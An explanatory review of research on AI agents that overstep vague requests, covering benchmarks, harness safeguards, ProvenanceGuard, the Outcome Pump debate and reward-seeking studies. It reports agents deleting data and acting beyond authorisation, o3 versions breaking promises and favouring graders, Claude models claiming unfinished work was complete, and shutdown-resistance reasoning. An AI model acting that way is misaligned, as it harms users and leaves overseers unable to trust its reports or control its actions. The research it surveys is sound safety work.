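Reviewers can disagree about what a user has authorised. In one task, the user asked the agent to send performance dates to a booking agent, and the agent also sent the venue, city, ticket tier and a short memo. A human reviewer labelled the extra details unauthorised, but the language model used to judge the runs did not.

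Agents overstepped in 14.0% of the runs in which they asked the user something before completing the task, and in 21.6% of the rest. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for model, harness, reasoning effort and subject area. But the difference doesn't prove that asking prevents overstepping, because agents chose when to ask and may have asked more in easier cases. In 68% of the runs with both an overstep and a question, the agent asked only after its first unauthorised action, too late to prevent it.

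*DEPUTYBENCH* (2026) tested whether agents check that they are allowed to do something, and found a similar problem of timing. In more than 99% of its 6,246 runs, agents read something before acting, but often not the information that mattered. In tasks where the action was forbidden, agents did harm before they had enough evidence to decide in 32.8% of runs. Some newer models were much more careful. GPT-6 Astra and Sol did so in only 7.2% and 9.7% of runs, and they looked up the relevant policy before acting in 93%. But not all newer models were this careful. Neon and Carbon opened protected material before or while looking up the policy in about 46% of runs.

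### What the harness can do

Ji and colleagues recommend giving agents an explicit tool for asking the user questions. Codex-5.1-mini asked in 31.8% of runs in Codex, its maker's own harness, and in 10.5% in OpenCode, where it more often stopped after only analysing or planning. Ji and colleagues suspect that Codex makes asking easier, though the two harnesses also differ in other ways.

The extra questions didn't reduce the harm. The model overstepped in 32.6% of all runs in Codex and 32.2% in OpenCode, and its safe success rate was lower in Codex (15.5%) than in OpenCode (25.3%). A run that ended in a question counted as no action, so some of those runs might have succeeded if a user had answered. But the model was evidently asking in the wrong runs, since a tool for asking helps only if the agent uses it when it would otherwise have guessed wrong.

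The harness can hold back every deletion until a person approves it, so confirmation doesn't have to depend on the agent's judgement. Crane argues that the agent must also be unable to complete the confirmation itself, for example because it arrives by text message. Rules in the agent's prompt offer less protection because the agent can ignore them, as the PocketOS agent did.

Asking for confirmation doesn't prevent overreach if the person approves the action anyway. Ji and colleagues cite a report by Anthropic that users of Claude Code approve 93% of permission prompts. That rate may be reasonable if most of the proposed actions are fine. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) looked at actions that went beyond the task. Participants who were asked to approve actions as they came up approved 96 of the 238 overreaching actions they were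 shown (40.3%).

Among the first 94 participants, having users write their own permission rules in advance blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than having them approve actions one at a time. Only 16 of the 94 wrote rules, but the study's main result was similar. People who had written rules also approved 66.8% of the overreaching actions they were still asked about.

It may be more effective to make fewer actions irreversible. Railway's website gave users 48 hours to undo a deletion, but deletion commands sent directly by a program took effect at once. After the PocketOS incident, Railway extended the 48-hour window to those commands, so a mistaken deletion can be reversed, just as a backup moved to the trash can be restored. Tokens that work only for one task or environment limit the damage further, since an agent confined to staging can't delete live data, even if it is wrong about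 what a command will do. For the most dangerous operations, Ji and colleagues suggest that the operating system should intercept the command and either block it or require outside approval.

### Tracing an action to the request

These safeguards treat every deletion alike, whether the user asked for it clearly, vaguely or not at all. She and colleagues designed a program called ProvenanceGuard that tries to tell the difference. Provenance analysis is an established method in database and security research for tracing where a result came from. ProvenanceGuard applies it to each tool call that would change something, and uses a language model to make three checks before the call runs:

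1. The tool has to suit the current step of the task. A tool for sending money fails if the step is to request money.
2. The values in the call have to come from the request or from earlier results. They needn't appear there word for word, so a payment of $1,700 passes if the user owes two months' rent at $850. Text that the agent is supposed to compose, such as the body of an email, is exempt.
3. No different action may pass the first two checks. The language model looks for alternatives without seeing the agent's proposal, so that it doesn't simply defend the agent's choice.

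Suppose the owner types "Delete the old backup" and the agent proposes to delete file A. The deletion tool suits the step, and A's path appears in the folder listing, so the call passes the first two checks. But a call to delete file B would also pass them, so ProvenanceGuard blocks the deletion, and the harness can ask the owner which file to delete.

She and colleagues tested this on records of agents' actions from two benchmarks, using 11 language models as checkers. The Agent-SafetyBench records were mostly underspecified requests, and the WorkBench records covered a wider range of office tasks. The researchers compared ProvenanceGuard with two single-prompt methods, one that asked whether an action was misaligned and one that explained the three checks. The table shows average percentages, and lower is better in every row.

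| | Simple prompt | Prompt with the three checks | ProvenanceGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned runs missed, Agent-SafetyBench | 44.3 | 14.7 | 2.1 |
| Misaligned runs missed, WorkBench | 32.4 | 20.9 | 18.7 |
| Aligned runs interrupted, Agent-SafetyBench | 10.9 | 12.0 | 14.5 |
| Successful runs interrupted, WorkBench | 31.2 | 36.8 | 13.0 |

Much of the improvement in detection came from telling the model what to look for. Separating the checks then greatly reduced interruptions on WorkBench. The third row is based on only 34 runs, so ProvenanceGuard might interrupt good actions noticeably more or less often than the table shows. It also made an average of 3.6 language model calls per case, which raised the average cost from $0.003 to $0.011, and even a fast model took about three seconds.

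The third check depends only on whether another reading exists, regardless of how likely that reading is or what a mistake would do. Applied strictly, it would block an agent that is 99% sure which file to rename, even though renaming the wrong one does little harm and is easy to undo. Combining the check with an estimate of the value of information would avoid some of these interruptions.

A more serious limitation is that ProvenanceGuard takes the current step from the agent's own plan. She and colleagues acknowledge that an action can fit the plan when the plan itself departs from what the user wanted. The PocketOS agent planned to fix a login problem by deleting a volume, and a tool for deleting volumes fits that step. ProvenanceGuard might therefore have allowed the call, whereas if Railway had required confirmation, a person would at least have seen the command.

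## Whether understanding what was meant is enough

Asking the user, looking around the folder and modelling how people choose their words can all help an agent understand what the user meant. For nearly twenty years, alignment researchers have argued about how much such understanding helps, because a system could know exactly what somebody wants and still do something else.

### Wishes that leave almost everything out

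Yudkowsky, in *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007), imagined a device called the Outcome Pump, which keeps resetting time until a specified outcome occurs. Its user is in a wheelchair outside a burning building, with their elderly mother trapped inside. The device doesn't take instructions in English, so the user identifies her with a photograph and sets the device to favour futures in which she is far from the centre of the building. The gas main then explodes and throws her body into the air.

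If the user adds a rule against explosions, she falls out of a window and breaks her neck. People don't think of excluding such outcomes because no human rescuer would consider them. Yudkowsky compares this to the mistake of biologists who expected selection for small populations to make animals breed with restraint. When researchers imposed such selection in the laboratory, the animals evolved cannibalism.

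Yudkowsky concludes that "there is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality." A person rejects blowing up the building by imagining what would happen, without needing a rule about explosions. A complete wish would therefore have to include the user's judgement of every possible result, including how they weigh the mother's life against her health, her peace of mind or the life of the family dog.

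The device also has a button for users who regret their wish, and it strongly avoids any future in which someone presses the button. This is meant to rule out results that upset the user. In the story, a burning beam kills the user before they can reach the button, and this outcome satisfies the device's settings just as well because no one presses the button.

In a note added in 2024, Yudkowsky stressed that the essay is about how much information human values contain. He wasn't predicting that a superintelligent machine would fail to understand them, since the Outcome Pump isn't intelligent. The argument is also strongest for a device that can bring about almost anything, and an agent with access to a single folder has far fewer ways to carry out a request badly.

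### Understanding without caring

A machine intelligent enough to be dangerous should be able to work out that nobody wants their mother thrown from a building, so the simplest remedy would be to tell it to do what people mean. *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation* goes further and argues that the machines in such disaster stories are logically incoherent, and that a real machine of this kind would probably detect the incoherence and redesign itself to be more stable and safer.

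In the best-known reply, Rob Bensinger, who worked with Yudkowsky at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argued that a system uses what it knows to pursue the goal it already has, so it can understand what the user meant without adopting that as its goal. Barnett (2023) discusses this reply in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*. MIRI's research agenda makes a similar point with the example that people who learn that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction don't give up contraceptives.

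The machine wouldn't necessarily repair itself, because it would judge any change to its design by its present goal. If its programmers told it to adopt friendlier values once it understood them, they would have to define "friendlier" in code before the machine could understand the word, and any mistake in that definition would guide its later changes.

An agent can know what people want and pursue something else without contradiction, as a successful fraudster does. The charge of incoherence is stronger against stories in which the machine's goal is an English sentence. If a machine aims to do what the sentence means, misreading it is a failure by the machine's own standard. The genie argument works only if the machine's real goal merely resembles what the sentence means, as a formula or a habit acquired in training might.

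Language models have weakened the part of the argument about timing. They learn a great deal about what people mean before developers train them to follow instructions, so developers can use that understanding to shape a model's behaviour. Barnett quotes Bensinger's admission that he and Yudkowsky didn't expect AI to reach the language ability of GPT-3 or GPT-4 so early. Developers still have to get the model to act on what it understands, and they can reward only what they can check.

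### What well-behaved language models show

Barnett argues that MIRI had treated two tasks as hard. The first is to obtain a function that evaluates outcomes about as well as an ordinary person does. The second is to make a machine pursue the outcomes this function rates highly.

GPT-4, a leading model in 2023, gave reasonable answers to moral questions and generally did what users intended instead of what they literally said. Barnett takes this as evidence that the first task is easier than MIRI had suggested. People can ask such a model whether an outcome is good and use its answer, which they couldn't do if its understanding were hidden. Barnett doesn't claim that GPT-4 cares about human values or solves the second task.

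One of Barnett's examples is a 2017 talk by Nate Soares of MIRI about Mickey Mouse's enchanted broom, which follows an order to fill a cauldron so literally that it floods the room. Soares called this "pretty realistic" for a fictional depiction of AI. Barnett expected that near-future AI systems would not fail dramatically at such tasks, and later experience mostly supports this. In publicised accidents such as the deletion of PocketOS's database, agents failed by guessing, writing a faulty command or exceeding a limit, rather than by taking an order too literally.

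MIRI's main reply is that the second task was always the harder one. In a passage Barnett quotes, Soares says most of the alignment problem is pointing a powerful AI at anything at all, rather than choosing what to point it at. This is compatible with Barnett's narrower claim about the first task.

A more direct reply is that human-level judgement may not be good enough. Suppose a model rates one plan in a thousand as excellent when it is terrible. A person who asks about ten plans will probably never encounter this error. A machine that searches a million plans for the highest rating will encounter it about a thousand times, and may well choose one of those plans. Barnett considers it unreasonable to demand more than human-level moral judgement, and points out that Yudkowsky's essay was about the judgements an ordinary person would make.

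Others reply that weak systems would behave well even if alignment were very hard. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the example of a system whose final goal is to make its project's sponsor happy. At first, it can do this only by pleasing the sponsor in ordinary ways, but it later becomes able to put electrodes in the sponsor's brain, which serves its goal better. Its earlier good behaviour can be sincere, because it doesn't require deception.

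How much today's models should change someone's mind therefore depends on what that person expected. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that aligning very capable AI will be easy or hard. If helpful language models had a probability of 90% on the "easy" view and 60% on the "hard" view, seeing them raises the probability of "easy" from 50% to 60%. If they were equally likely on both views, it stays at 50%. Someone who had expected models to repeatedly carry out instructions in harmful ways that nobody intended should change their mind by much more.

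Both sides accept that advanced AI will understand people, that understanding doesn't guarantee motivation, and that language models usually do what users mean. They disagree about whether a powerful optimiser could safely rely on a judge with ordinary human accuracy, and about how much can be inferred about far more capable models from the behaviour of current ones. They also disagree about what MIRI used to claim, though Barnett thinks this matters much less than which arguments are correct today.

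### Doing what the user means, and checking

Some alignment researchers would give a machine the goal of following instructions as the user meant them, and of checking with the user before doing anything they might not want. Supporters call this "do what I mean and check", and would use it instead of giving the machine a full set of human values.

They compare the machine to a good employee. When first asked to prepare some reports, the employee confirms which reports are wanted, where the data will come from and when the reports will be ready. An employee told to increase sales of one product doesn't do it by taking customers from another product. Even when quite sure that the boss secretly wants a holiday, the employee doesn't clear the boss's calendar without asking.

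The last case separates this proposal from an assistance game, where the machine tries to serve what the person wants. Here the machine only needs to learn what people mean by what they say, which language models already do fairly well. Nobody has to settle what is good for humanity before switching it on. Users can also tell the machine to be honest about its plans, and correct it as it becomes more capable. Correcting it depends on progress being slow enough, perhaps over months or years, for people to notice problems and respond.

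Supporters have since acknowledged serious problems. A machine whose top priority is its latest instruction has a reason to resist anyone who tries to stop or redirect it, as does any machine with a fixed goal. The designers could make following future instructions the top priority instead, but the machine would still have a reason to avoid shutdown. They could then rank shutdown commands first, future instructions second and the current task third. A language model might follow such a ranking, but the ranking has to cover every important conflict correctly.

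The machine also has to identify whose instructions count, which includes recognising impostors, dealing with owners who disagree, and determining who takes over if its owner dies. Current language models are vulnerable to jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions, and training that strongly favours obedience could make this worse. Even a perfectly obedient machine would be unsafe if the people in charge of it gave it harmful instructions.

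Finally, developers train models to follow instructions, refuse harmful requests, and solve hard problems, and these aims can conflict. A model with lasting memory can reason about such a conflict, reach a conclusion about what its goals really require, and keep acting on that conclusion.

### When the check itself is wrong

An agent that checks whenever a goal is unclear has to judge whether the goal is unclear, and it can get this wrong too. Checking that judgement would require another judgement. Critics argue that this regress can end only in a system that is already reliably aligned, in which case checking hasn't solved the problem.

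The usual reply is that the check doesn't have to be perfect. Developers can train an agent on cases where users later complained about a misunderstanding, and it will gradually get better at telling when a task description is too vague. The check also only needs to catch the differences that matter. Suppose an agent misreads 50 of 1,000 requests. If 45 of those mistakes each do the user 1 point of harm and the other 5 each do 100, the total is 545. A check that catches four of the five large mistakes and none of the small ones reduces the total to 145.

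A harness outside the agent can also end the regress by holding back every permanent deletion. Someone must still decide in advance which actions it holds back, but that is a narrower question than what a user meant.

Asking for confirmation is less useful if the request repeats the agent's misunderstanding. The PocketOS agent believed it was deleting a volume that affected only the test system. If it had asked "May I delete the unused test volume?", the company might have agreed. A message from the hosting provider listing the databases on the volume would have been much more likely to reveal the mistake, because the list wouldn't have depended on the agent's beliefs.

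These replies work well against honest mistakes, but less well if the agent is trying to get past the check. An agent rewarded when the user clicks "yes" could learn to write reassuring summaries, or to ask about details that users always approve. It could also become so confident in its reading that it stops asking, as in the problem of fully updated deference. The value of a check therefore depends partly on what the agent is trying to achieve.

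### Acting on what the grader wants

Language models learn much of their behaviour from graders, which are programs or models that score their outputs during training. A model might learn to do what users want, or to do whatever it thinks the grader will reward. Both lead to the same behaviour as long as the grader rewards what users want. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to tell them apart.

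They trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. One copy's documents implied that the grader prefers one programming style and users prefer another. The other copy's documents reversed the preferences. The researchers then gave both copies the same programming tasks and measured

grader gap = rate of the style when the grader prefers it − rate of the style when users prefer it

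If a model uses a style in 80% of programs when the grader prefers it and 30% when users prefer it, the gap is 50 percentage points. A model that followed users would have a negative gap. In other versions, the grader's preference conflicted with that of OpenAI's leadership or with an invented European law.

The parties' preferences must conflict. In early trials, the documents gave only one party's preference, and models often concluded that the other parties wanted the same thing. A model that did what the grader wanted might therefore have been trying to please the user. The researchers also avoided stating the preferences in the prompt, because a capable model may disbelieve them or realise that it is being tested.

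They checked the method on three models they had trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, each model sided with the party it had learned to please. They then applied the method to versions of o3, an OpenAI model from 2025, saved at different points in a training run for capabilities, with no safety training. Across 14 programming tests, later versions generally sided more with the grader. When the documents set two other parties against each other, the model's preference between them changed much less.

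In another test, on honesty, the model promised a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then found it couldn't finish its task without the tool. The documents said either that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, or the reverse. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty |
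|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late version looks very honest or very dishonest depending on what it believes about its grader. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a second test, in which a model suffers consequences unless it falsifies reports to a regulator. The model's belief about its grader again made little difference to the early version's behavior and a large difference to the late version's.

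Such a model can fully understand a request and still not fulfil it. A user asked a late version for a random odd number, but a stray block of data in the prompt indicated that a grader would reward even numbers. The model worked out both what the user wanted and what the grader would reward, and answered "4".

The same tendency would be harder to notice with an underspecified goal. Suppose a grader rewards an agent when one old backup is gone, but not for asking a question. An agent that seeks this reward would delete a file even if it knew the owner would rather be asked, and the deletion would look like an ordinary guess about an unclear instruction. This could help explain why agents that can detect missing information often act anyway. But Højmark and colleagues gave their models conflicting preferences, not ambiguous instructions, so nobody has tested this explanation directly.

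The results also come from unreleased versions of an older model, and the trend was stronger in some tests than in others. The documents may have favoured one party in ways the researchers didn't notice. Newer models show related signs, however. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4.8 showed internal signs of being aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even when neither the prompt nor the model mentioned grading.

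### Work that only looks finished

Released models also sometimes behave as if looking successful mattered more than doing what the user wanted. *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (Redwood Research, April 2026) describes one safety researcher's experience working mainly with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. On large tasks, the models often skipped difficult parts and then reported that they had finished. When asked "Did you complete the full instructions?", they typically admitted at once that they hadn't.

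In one case, the researcher asked Opus 4.5 to convert a program to a different way of handling simultaneous tasks. The model wrote new versions of most of the functions but left the program using the old ones. The existing tests still passed because nothing they tested had changed. The model described this as an "additive approach" that kept the old versions for compatibility.

In another, a model merged several attempts at the same problem without mentioning that one got its excellent score by cheating. When asked, the model said so immediately. The researcher calls this pattern "apparent-success-seeking" and suspects that it comes from training on tasks that are hard to grade. On this view, the pattern is a collection of habits that earned reward and involves no deliberate plan to deceive anyone.

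The quick admissions suggest that the models understood the request, but they don't prove that a model knew its work was incomplete when it wrote the report. It may have first compared the work with the instructions when asked directly. The researcher accepts that some of these failures may be due to limited ability.

The account also gives a practical example of the regress objection. To stop Opus 4.5 from finishing early, the researcher set up the harness so that the model could exit only after stating that it had completed a checklist. The harness couldn't check whether the statement was true, and sometimes it wasn't. Adding a second model as a reviewer helped, but the first model's descriptions of its work sometimes misled the reviewer.

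This is an informed observation that doesn't measure how often such failures occur. The researcher was giving models unusually hard tasks and long periods without supervision, and notes that closely supervised programming probably goes better. Both models are several versions old. The researcher sees about a 70% chance that these problems will be greatly reduced within a year on comparable tasks, but expects similar ones to persist where even experts find the work hard to check.

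### Measuring genie-like behaviour

Users need to know how often an agent does something they never wanted, whatever its motives. Schneier and Raghavan propose measuring this with a "Genie coefficient", named after the Gini coefficient that economists use for inequality. It would measure a model and its harness together.

They distinguish two kinds of failure. A "Dionysus" genie, named after the god who granted King Midas's wish for a golden touch, does the wrong thing because it takes the request too literally. Asked to deal with spam calls, it changes the user's phone number. A "golem" does the right thing but disregards the damage it causes along the way. Asked for a concert ticket, it rents servers and poses as millions of buyers, which gets the user a ticket by crowding out everyone else. An agent can fail both ways at once. The coefficient excludes plain errors and cases where a third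 party has tricked the agent.

UnderSpecBench already does part of this. It counts wrong targets separately from actions that go too far, which roughly matches the distinction. Schneier and Raghavan would add tasks that can't be done honestly, and present the same request in contexts that call for different actions. They would judge agents by their worst behaviour and weight each failure by the harm it would cause.

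Scoring agents by their worst behaviour is difficult because the result depends on the number of runs. An agent that does something terrible in 1% of runs has about a 10% chance of doing so at least once in 10 runs, and a 63% chance in 100. More testing is therefore likely to make an agent look worse, and scores are comparable only if every agent gets the same number of runs. Weighting by harm also requires someone to decide how bad different harms are relative to each other, such as unwanted phone numbers and a lost database.

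The standard for success is what a reasonable person would have taken the request to mean, and people would have to judge that. They will sometimes disagree, as a human reviewer and a language model did in AuthorizationBench. Schneier and Raghavan note that people of different ages and cultures are more likely to misunderstand each other, which would affect the judges too. A benchmark could record the share of judges who found an action acceptable, and penalise an agent less for a choice that divided them.

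An agent's reading of a request can be reasonable and still wrong. Suppose an owner asks an agent to delete the backup labelled "archive", which is B, but means A. Most judges would accept the deletion of B. A good Genie coefficient would show only that an agent interprets requests as a sensible stranger would. Some users expect more from an assistant that has read their email for a year.

Schneier and Raghavan also want to use the standard to assign responsibility. Users would be responsible for what they plainly intended by their requests, and an AI that betrayed that intent would count as misbehaving. A reader commenting on the essay objects that people who choose an unreliable tool are responsible for the results, just as a construction company is if it builds a bridge with weak steel. The coefficient could help even on that view, because a company that had seen an agent's score could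 hardly claim that it couldn't have foreseen the failure.

Models that seek reward pose a more serious problem for the measurement. An agent that recognises a test and believes the judges reward restraint may behave better in the test than in real work. Højmark and colleagues found that when models were tested directly on whether they would side with users or graders, they sometimes recognised the test and chose the user because they expected that answer to score well.
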